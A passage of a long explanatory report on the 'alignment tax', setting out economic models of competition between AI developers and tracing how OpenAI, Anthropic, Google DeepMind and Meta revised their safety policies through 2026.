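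Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. The rise is only weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because the same essay also called for an industry-wide slowdown and for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

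## Economic models of competition between AI developers

The alignment tax matters more to a developer that can lose its customers and its lead to a rival. In most models of this situation by economists and AI researchers, competition can push developers to take more risk than they would if they decided together. The models give different results on whether a lower tax, more computing power or better information about rivals would help.

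Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that if two companies start with equally capable language models, and one company's safeguards make its model worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to switch to the other. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because business customers can switch suppliers cheaply. As an example, he noted that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He warned that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

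### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms share a market worth $10 billion a year in profit. Both use a safeguard that reduces their product's performance by 5%, and a firm loses half a percentage point of market share for each 1% its product performs below its rival's. A firm that drops the safeguard while its rival keeps it gains 2.5 points of market share, worth $250 million a year.

The safeguard also lowers the firm's chance of a serious accident that year by one percentage point. If an accident would cost the firm $40 billion, dropping the safeguard adds $400 million to its expected losses, so the firm keeps it. If an accident would cost $10 billion, the added loss is only $100 million, so the firm drops it. In general, a firm that considers only profit drops the safeguard if:

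M × k × τ > Δp × L

Here M is the size of the market, τ is the tax, k is the market share lost per unit of tax, Δp is the reduction in accident probability, and L is what an accident would cost the firm. With these numbers, the firm is indifferent when L is $25 billion.

The rival faces the same choice. The table shows how much the firm gains or loses each year, relative to a market in which both firms keep the safeguard, if an accident would cost it $10 billion.

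| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the safeguard | 0 | −$250 million |
| Firm drops it | +$150 million | −$100 million |

Whatever the rival does, the firm is $150 million better off without the safeguard. But if both drop it, their market shares return to where they started and each is $100 million worse off than before. Four changes would each lead the firm to keep it:

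| Change | Market gain from dropping | Added accident loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | $100 million |
| Liability raises the firm's accident cost to $40 billion | $250 million | $400 million |
| An enforced rule makes both firms keep the safeguard | none | $100 million |
| Customers who value safety take back 2 points of market share | $50 million | $100 million |
| The tax falls from 5% to 1% | $50 million | $100 million |

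**Liability** deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. If the firm is worth $15 billion, its expected loss can't exceed $150 million, however much damage it does to others, and it still drops the safeguard. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect companies to give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason. A liable firm can also pass the cost on to others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a company that supplies a model to other firms. Making the supplier liable encourages safety investment directly but discourages it indirectly, and which effect is larger depends on the kind of accident cost. In one case, the supplier raises its fees and nobody invests more in safety.

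A common rule needs enforcement, because each firm still gains $150 million by breaking it alone. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $300 million to deter this. The rule must also cover every supplier that customers could switch to.

**Customers who value safety** can reward it only if they can see it. Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, because outsiders struggle to judge the safety of a complex system before it fails. Customers do notice some failures, though. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many types of accident, safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should increase spending on safety. It also argues that leading developers neglect research into rare catastrophes, which customers have not experienced.

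The decision changes once the tax falls below 2%. Several of the newer training methods described earlier have a tax that low on ability tests, but customers may care more about refusals, which those tests don't measure.

### Cooperation between rivals

Askell and colleagues call this situation a collective action problem: all the companies would be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

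- the companies trust one another
- they gain a lot if all of them cooperate
- a company that cooperates alone loses little
- a company that defects alone gains little
- they all lose a lot if all of them defect.

In the two-firm example, a company that keeps the safeguard while its rival drops it loses $250 million, and the rival gains $150 million. Trust between the firms wouldn't be enough to preserve the safeguard, because even a firm that is certain its rival will keep the safeguard profits by dropping its own.

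Repeated competition can change that. Suppose each firm keeps the safeguard until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that defects now gains $150 million this year but loses $100 million in every later year. If the chance that the market lasts another year is always at least 60%, the expected later losses are at least as large as the gain. This deterrent works only if the firms can see each other's safeguards and expect the market to last long enough for the later losses to matter. Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a single round, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate.

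They also say that their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage for the company that moves first. That assumption may be wrong, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn what customers and regulators want. If those benefits are large, companies have less reason to hurry and to cut corners. They don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it in order to study a bad case.

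### A race to build the first powerful AI

The best-known model goes to the other extreme and gives everything to the winner. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins.
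4. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A high μ means skill counts for much more than cutting corners. Another number, e, measures enmity between the teams, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows any team's capability, the solution takes one step. Lowering safety by a small amount δ raises a team's chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added δ to the risk of disaster. Safety settles where the gain and the loss are equal:

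s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster at full enmity:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
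| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not in the second row when μ is 10. In that case, only a team that knows it is weak takes risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when five teams compete.

Information about rivals tends to raise the danger in this model, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it cuts corners to stay ahead. Later work mostly finds the opposite, which weakens the case for secrecy. For example, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite a model in which making capabilities public lowers the risk, unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

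Armstrong and colleagues also assume a fixed alignment tax rate. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so no team can find a safety method that lowers the score less, and the tax cannot be negative.

### When safety becomes cheaper

In the two-firm example, a smaller tax kept the safeguard in place. But a firm could also respond to a smaller tax by building a more dangerous system. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, drivers who feel protected by a seat belt may drive faster.

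Robert Trager and four co-authors modeled the tradeoff between safety and performance when AI developers compete, and *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets readers change the model's settings. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, the group that made the app with Trager, opens with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company. A few years later, the systems on the market are as risky as before, because the companies have used the discovery to win customers with more capable systems at the old level of risk.

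Suppose a firm's accident risk is 0.02 percentage points per unit of performance, and it releases a system with 100 units, for a risk of 2%. A discovery then halves the risk per unit. If the firm changes nothing else, its risk falls to 1%. If it raises performance to 200 units, its risk returns to 2%. If nobody can yet build a system above 120 units, its risk can't exceed 1.2%.

Modeling Cooperation calls such a ceiling the performance boundary. Careless firms are already at the boundary, so cheaper safety makes them safer. Firms that had been limiting performance for the sake of safety may respond by limiting it less, so a small discovery that makes safety cheaper may do no good. Total risk can even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the boundary.

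There is little direct evidence of risk compensation in AI. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may be an example, since making models more reliable may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. That is plausible, but nobody knows what those companies would have released without RLHF.

Jensen and colleagues ask a related question about the price of computing. Firms buy computing and split it between performance, p, and safety, s, where s is the odds against the firm causing a disaster:

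p = B × (computing for performance)^β

s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The parameter θ is the "safety tax". The higher it is, the harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If a firm doubles its computing for both safety and performance, s, the odds of no disaster, changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1 (an 80% chance of no disaster), the doubling improves the odds to 5.7 to 1 when θ is 0 but worsens them to 2.8 to 1 when θ is 2.

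When firms are identical, more expensive computing makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues also find that a very large subsidy to one firm can make disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes, because a firm that far ahead can afford to spend on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, even when it goes to the firm that is somewhat more worried about safety. These results come from solving the model numerically for chosen settings, so they are weaker than theorems.

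### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

The two-firm example assumes that an accident harms only the firm that causes it, but a catastrophe would harm every firm. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

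If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. As Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not the firm had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose each firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and winning without one is worth 20. The chance of catastrophe is 10% with four equal firms in the race and 9% if one drops out.

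- A firm that races can expect 0.9 × 20/4 − 10 = −5.5.
- A firm that drops out can expect −9.

The firm expects to lose by racing, but it expects to lose more by staying out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision to race because the firm bears it either way. This result depends on how much of the danger comes from the firm itself. If dropping out lowered the chance of catastrophe to 5%, the firm's expected payoff outside the race would be −5, and it would be right to leave.

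Firms can also slow down without leaving. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once AI capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. If the hazard is low, they race. At intermediate levels, racing and joint restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Higher hazard and faster safety progress both favour restraint, a more hopeful result than risk compensation suggests. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when disaster risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. This makes restraint fragile when firms can't observe each other, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

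Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one firm's credible commitment to safer development can lead rivals to slow down too, leaving everyone better off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by contrast, finds that when one of three laboratories adopts the pace that would suit all of them, the others slow only part of the way to that pace.

Gan's model also suggests how much a common rule could achieve. The racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule limiting the share of computing they spend on capability research extends this to 69 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the intensity of competition so that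 the racing laboratories would choose that speed. The model therefore assumes a fast race rather than predicting one. It shows what a rule might achieve in such a race if extra time makes AI as much safer as Gan assumes.

### Who should give up computing for safety

A developer that wants to use more compute for safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two options for a single regulated laboratory over the same 18 months. At the start, 50% of the laboratory's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

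Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger at every later moment by e^(−S). A year of research with 5% of computing power cuts the danger to 36% of what it would have been, and a year with 14.8% cuts it to 25%. Returns diminish because nearly tripling the computing power makes learning only 36% faster.

If the computing comes out of customers' share, capability advances on schedule but customers get less service. Taking it from capability research instead slows the whole process. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but the laboratory spends longer at each level, and customers wait longer for better models and for the computing that will be freed when capability research ends. Halving capability research's share of computing delays that end by 4.1 months.

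The main case allows customers to lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the period. Raising the safety share to a constant 14.8% by cutting these services lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending most of the extra computing early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects everything that comes later and customers have less to lose while models are weaker. If the probability starts at 25%, the same early spending lowers it to 14%. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the 51% figure by less than one percentage point.

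The computing for extra safety work should come from customers' share if customers could use more than 63.5% of the total once capability research ends and frees its computing, because delaying that point would hurt them a lot. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. Capability research should also give up computing if it starts with more than 64% of the total. Gan notes that in the first half of 2026 at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending went to something other than paying customers, which points to cutting capability research. However, that figure includes free users and internal work, so the research share could still be below 64%.

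The fall in the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% depends heavily on judgement. Gan set the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%, another figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario. He also assumed that the danger ends after the 18 months. If the danger continues, a constant customer-funded rule with the same budget leaves the probability at 99%.

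Gan's laboratory also has no competitor for its customers. Raising the safety share to 14.8% reduces the customers' share of computing from 45% to 35%, which leaves each customer with 22% less. With a competitor, as in the two-firm example, some customers would leave, and the laboratory would have a reason to take the computing from research instead or to skip the safety work. Taking the computing from customers is therefore much easier under a rule that binds every developer.

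### Which conclusions survive

The most robust result is that a common rule works better than restraint by one firm. This holds whether the prize is market share or being first to AGI, and whether an accident harms one firm or all of them. The size of the advantage depends on how rivals respond when one firm shows restraint, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues differ from Gan on that response.

The claim that more competitors mean more danger is less certain. It has an exception in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and it depends on firms gaining more from speed than from safety. Where customers can see failures and punish firms for them, an extra competitor may make each firm more careful.

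These models support no general conclusion about how computing affects safety. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing can raise or lower safety, depending on θ. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources for each firm lower the risk when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. A government that taxed or subsidised computing without knowing which case applied could increase the risk.

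### What nobody has measured

The two-firm example shows how much the missing numbers matter. The firm keeps a safeguard with a 5% tax if the accident cost is above the value in the last column.

| Market share lost per 1% of tax | Reduction in accident probability | Break-even accident cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5 points | $1 billion |
| 0.5 points | 1 point | $25 billion |
| 2 points | 0.1 points | $1 trillion |

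None of these rows is absurd, and the break-even cost varies a thousandfold.

Gan cites an estimate that, in the short run, a 1% rise in the price of language models reduces their use by slightly more than 1%. This is the closest thing to a measurement of customers' response. If a 5% performance tax has the same effect as a 5% price rise, a firm with half the market would lose about 5% of its sales, or 2.5 percentage points of market share, which matches the example. But customers who use less don't necessarily move to a rival, and their response could be larger over several years or when a model refuses a request.

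Nobody has even roughly estimated the other quantities: how much a given safeguard lowers the probability of a catastrophe, how much harder safety becomes as capability rises (θ), how much being first is worth, and how strongly developers would prefer one another's success to a disaster. Gan writes that testing his model would require records of research computing, customer use and idle capacity, as well as measures of capability progress and of how much particular safety work reduces assessed danger. Developers don't yet keep the necessary records. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but the figure covers a single week in 2026 and relies on staff's best-effort labels.

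## Company documents and events: safeguards under competition

Developers don't keep the records needed to test these economic models, but they do publish and revise their safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten theirs to take less careful rivals into account. Neither appears to have removed a safeguard already in use because a competitor lacked it. In the second half of 2026, both strengthened their safeguards and delayed some of their training.

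### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, dates from December 2023. It barred the company from releasing a model whose risk was still above "medium" after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, took effect on 15 April 2025. It replaced the old risk levels with two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and added a section on rivals. If another developer releases a system above either threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

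- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI must announce the change publicly
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's stated reason is that a careless rival limits how much good OpenAI's safeguards can do. Suppose a screen on OpenAI's model stops 100 people a year from getting help with a weapon. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no screen, and 90 of those people switch to it. OpenAI's screen has the same drawbacks as before but now stops only 10 people. Every other developer can make the same calculation, so each may decide that its own screen isn't worth keeping, even though the screens would stop all 100 people if every developer kept one.

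The third condition is weaker than it looks. If a rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would be more protective and so meet the condition. The first condition would prevent a large reduction in safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose, and the three conditions don't apply to that judgement.

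Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the rival clause and of a second change, which ended mandatory testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for users. Its stated reason for the second change did not involve competitors.

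Pressure to release models sooner may also have caused both changes. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the rival clause, and it does not seem to have announced one.

### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2 of the policy (2025), if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stricter security, Anthropic would pause until that security was in place.

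The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace how it grew:

| Period | When rivals' conduct could affect Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|
| From September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| From October 2024 | When another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
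| From February 2026 | From the outset, because Anthropic promises the strongest safeguards only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards too |

The 2024 exception would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not promise to stay safer than the rival, as OpenAI did.

Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model changed from a requirement for Anthropic's future models to a recommendation. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

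Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy in anticipation of losing ground and does not claim to have lost any already.

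The policy now contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that could transform research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided this costs Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. It doesn't promise to delay in this case.

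None of these requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the racing models predict the most danger. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and made this explicit in April after readers found the February wording unclear (Anthropic, 2026).

### Other possible causes of Anthropic's change

Anthropic (2026), the announcement of version 3.0, gives reasons beyond competition. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. A company might also be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, and Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

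Anthropic's models were also getting close to the thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold. Williams and Freund point out that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Safeguards can weaken this way even without a rival, if their cost influences when a company judges that it needs them.

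Government pressure may also have contributed to the revision. The headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* connects the change with threats from the US Department of Defense. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the department, and the timing alone can't show that the threats influenced the policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

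An earlier and less prominent change fits the cost explanation better than the rivalry one. In May 2025, Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. On 14 May it narrowed the security requirements. The standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and Anthropic extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that dangerous misuse was more likely to come from many users bypassing the safeguards than from a few employees stealing the model. That argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic had to meet it.

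### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made its safeguards partly conditional a year before Anthropic's revision. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. It warned that Google might not adopt the framework's protocols itself unless others adopted similar ones. Semafor reported in 2026 that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

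Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, took rivals into account in its definition of danger. Its most serious category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that only matched what a rival had already released might therefore fall outside the category, without Meta needing to invoke an exception.

### The dispute over slowing down in autumn 2026

If no company can slow down alone, companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law may forbid it. By September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had publicly called for the leading developers to slow down and had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the developers could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

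On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The lawsuit doesn't establish that such an agreement exists, but it shows that the joint restraint favoured in most economic models carries a legal risk that a company avoids by racing. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

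The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, also gave the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In a personal estimate rather than a company response, he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but he judged current models to be low-risk.

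By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's former job gives his criticism weight. But a general complaint about culture doesn't show which safeguard a company weakened, or whether it did so to save money, release sooner or for some other reason.

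### Safeguards kept or strengthened

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest evidence against a simple race to the bottom. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring beyond the training it had considered most dangerous. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August because they did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

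On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking and required stronger safeguards. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. Some Astra training continued in August, before the final classification, so the episode doesn't clearly show whether OpenAI follows its own rule. But OpenAI did accept delays and extra computing costs when a rival might have used the time to catch up.

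The attack may explain this better than the written policy does. It gave OpenAI legal and reputational reasons to act, and a better idea of how much damage an accident could do.

Anthropic's record shows an even larger gap between wording and conduct. In February it dropped its commitment to pause, but it held back training twice later in the year. The second delay came soon after it reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic reported reaching the threshold in an amended securities filing of November 2026, based on its expectations of future models. A similar threshold in the 2025 policy would have required security against hostile states, though the definitions differ, so that requirement might not have applied. Anthropic still delayed its next model partly to improve the security of its weights.

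Competition can also spread safeguards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own first policy, and that some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks. It's harder to tell how much Anthropic influenced any of them, since governments were also asking for these policies.

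### Customers who pay for reliability

Business customers have their own reasons to want some safeguards. A company that lets an AI agent edit its accounts loses money if the agent deletes them, so it may pay more for one that stays within its instructions. It gains much less from a classifier that blocks questions about weapons, because the classifier mostly protects people outside the company. Competition should therefore support safeguards that protect the customer more than those that protect other people.

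Anthropic has announced that the accounting firm KPMG is making Claude available to its entire workforce of more than 276,000 people. The deal shows that Claude's safeguards did not deter a very large customer, but it does not show that KPMG chose Claude because of them. Finding out whether customers value a given safeguard would require comparing what they pay for otherwise similar models with and without it.

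Anthropic's 2025 policy shows some concern about customers' reactions. When several temporary safeguards were equally acceptable on safety grounds, Anthropic would choose the one that changed customers' experience least, so customers' convenience was only a tie-breaker in that case.

### Do leading companies want rules to burden rivals?

When a leading company asks for regulation, critics often suspect that it wants to hold back competitors. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. The economic argument is plausible. A rule that costs every developer $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10% from one with $200 million. The leader's costs rise too, but it may gain more from having fewer competitors.

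A leader also gains if a law requires what it already does, because it can comply more cheaply than a company starting from nothing. Anthropic writes that its framework helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish similar documents.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic does not see regulation mainly as a way to hurt competitors. Its policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, which would leave the burden mainly on Anthropic and its closest rivals. Williams and Freund also criticise the company for pushing less hard for strong regulation than its own argument requires. If hurting competitors were its main aim, it would have reason to push harder.

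A company may ask for regulation because it is concerned about safety, but a company that cares only about its own profits may also want a common rule, as in the two-firm example. We therefore can't infer a company's motive from the request alone. A rule's effect on smaller firms depends on its details, especially which firms are exempt and how much of the cost is fixed.

### Cheap Chinese models and the price of safeguards

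Even a rule that binds every American developer would leave customers free to choose some foreign models. A report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). According to the report, companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well.

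This shows that price matters to these customers, but safeguards probably account for little of the difference in price. Suppose, for illustration, that an American model costs $10 per million tokens and a Chinese one costs $1. If price follows computing cost, removing a screen that adds 0.8% to the computing, as estimated earlier for Anthropic's newer classifiers, would lower the American price by about $0.08, or 1% of the price gap. Removing the original classifiers, which added 23.7%, would lower it by $1.92, or 21% of the gap. Either way, the American model would still cost several times as much as the Chinese one.

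Safeguards may have a larger effect on whether a company can offer downloadable weights. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that users could probably remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, so a model with public weights might never pass the safety tests required under ASL-3. A developer that follows such a rule can't sell to customers who want to run and modify a model themselves. Those lost sales are part of the alignment tax, although ability tests and computing bills don't include them.

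### Lost performance, delay or rivalry?

The companies' stated reasons say little about the size of the tax:

| Change | Stated reason | Type of cost in that reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival has weaker safeguards (April 2025) | A careless rival limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve | None |
| OpenAI stops requiring tests of persuasion (April 2025) | Persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm | None |
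| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard (May 2025) | Misuse by many users is the more likely threat | None |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause (February 2026) | Careless developers would set the pace, and a company may be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone | Delay, and the cost of future safeguards |

These reasons do not include safeguards making models less capable or customers disliking refusals. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", even though it expected the security standard to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. It was worried about the time and effort that later safeguards would take.

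OpenAI's rival clause is less directly connected to the tax. In terms of the two-firm example, OpenAI argues that a careless rival reduces the accident losses that a safeguard prevents. If safeguards cost nothing, OpenAI would have no reason to lower them even when a rival is careless, so the clause implies that they cost something. But the clause would make equal sense whether the tax were 1% or 20%.

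Taken at face value, the documents suggest that rivalry mattered most, followed by delay, and that lost performance hardly mattered. But companies choose which reasons to publish, and blaming reckless rivals sounds better than admitting that customers were annoyed. That the documents rarely mention performance is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't matter.

### Why the policy changes cannot settle the cause

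Between 2023 and 2026, models became more capable, competition intensified, the required safeguards became stricter and American politics turned against regulation. Any of these could have led a company to relax its policy. Because they happened together, and there are only four main policy changes at two companies to examine, many explanations fit equally well.

The cases aren't independent either. OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy as a model for its own safety reports and Meta's framework as a source for its own criteria, so companies may have copied similar clauses from one another. Published policies also leave out most day-to-day decisions. A company can shorten a test or loosen a classifier without changing its policy, or keep a strict safeguard that its policy now allows it to drop.

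To isolate the effect of the tax, researchers need a case in which the tax for one safeguard changed while competition stayed the same. The large drop in the computation that Anthropic's classifiers require is a promising one. After such a drop, the share of a company's traffic covered by that safeguard might rise from 40% to 70%, while coverage by safeguards whose tax had not changed might rise from 40% to 50%. The 10-point rise would reflect whatever affected all the safeguards, such as politics or pressure from rivals. The remaining 20 points of the first safeguard's rise would estimate the effect of the lower tax, provided coverage would otherwise have followed the same trend in both cases.

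Researchers can study the effects of competition by looking at how companies test their models after a rival's release. If a company usually spends 30 days on safety tests but repeatedly spends only 20 in the weeks after a competitor's launch, rivalry probably shortens testing. Researchers would need the start and end dates of each test, including for models that the company never released. They would also need records of the safeguards that staff proposed and managers rejected, with the reasons written down at the time.

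Customers' reactions are easier to measure. A developer could randomly assign users to stricter or looser versions of a low-risk refusal rule and count how many in each group leave. The results could be used to estimate the market share lost per unit of alignment tax without putting anyone in serious danger.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's new policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, to approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on how little risk Anthropic would add to what others already create. If Anthropic published each approval, with the safeguard it would otherwise have required and the expected cost and delay, outsiders could begin to count how often a rival's conduct changed a decision.

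## Studies of past regulation: effects on productivity, jobs and innovation

Researchers can compare a safeguard whose tax has fallen with safeguards whose tax has not. Economists already use this kind of comparison to measure the cost of regulation. They have found that rules usually cost regulated firms something. The average loss is often a few percent of output or less, but some firms lose several times the average and others lose nothing.

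### Comparing regulated and unregulated firms

Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose that over five years, output at a group of regulated factories rises from 100 to 103, while output at similar unregulated factories rises from 100 to 106:

effect of the rule = (103 − 100) − (106 − 100) = −3

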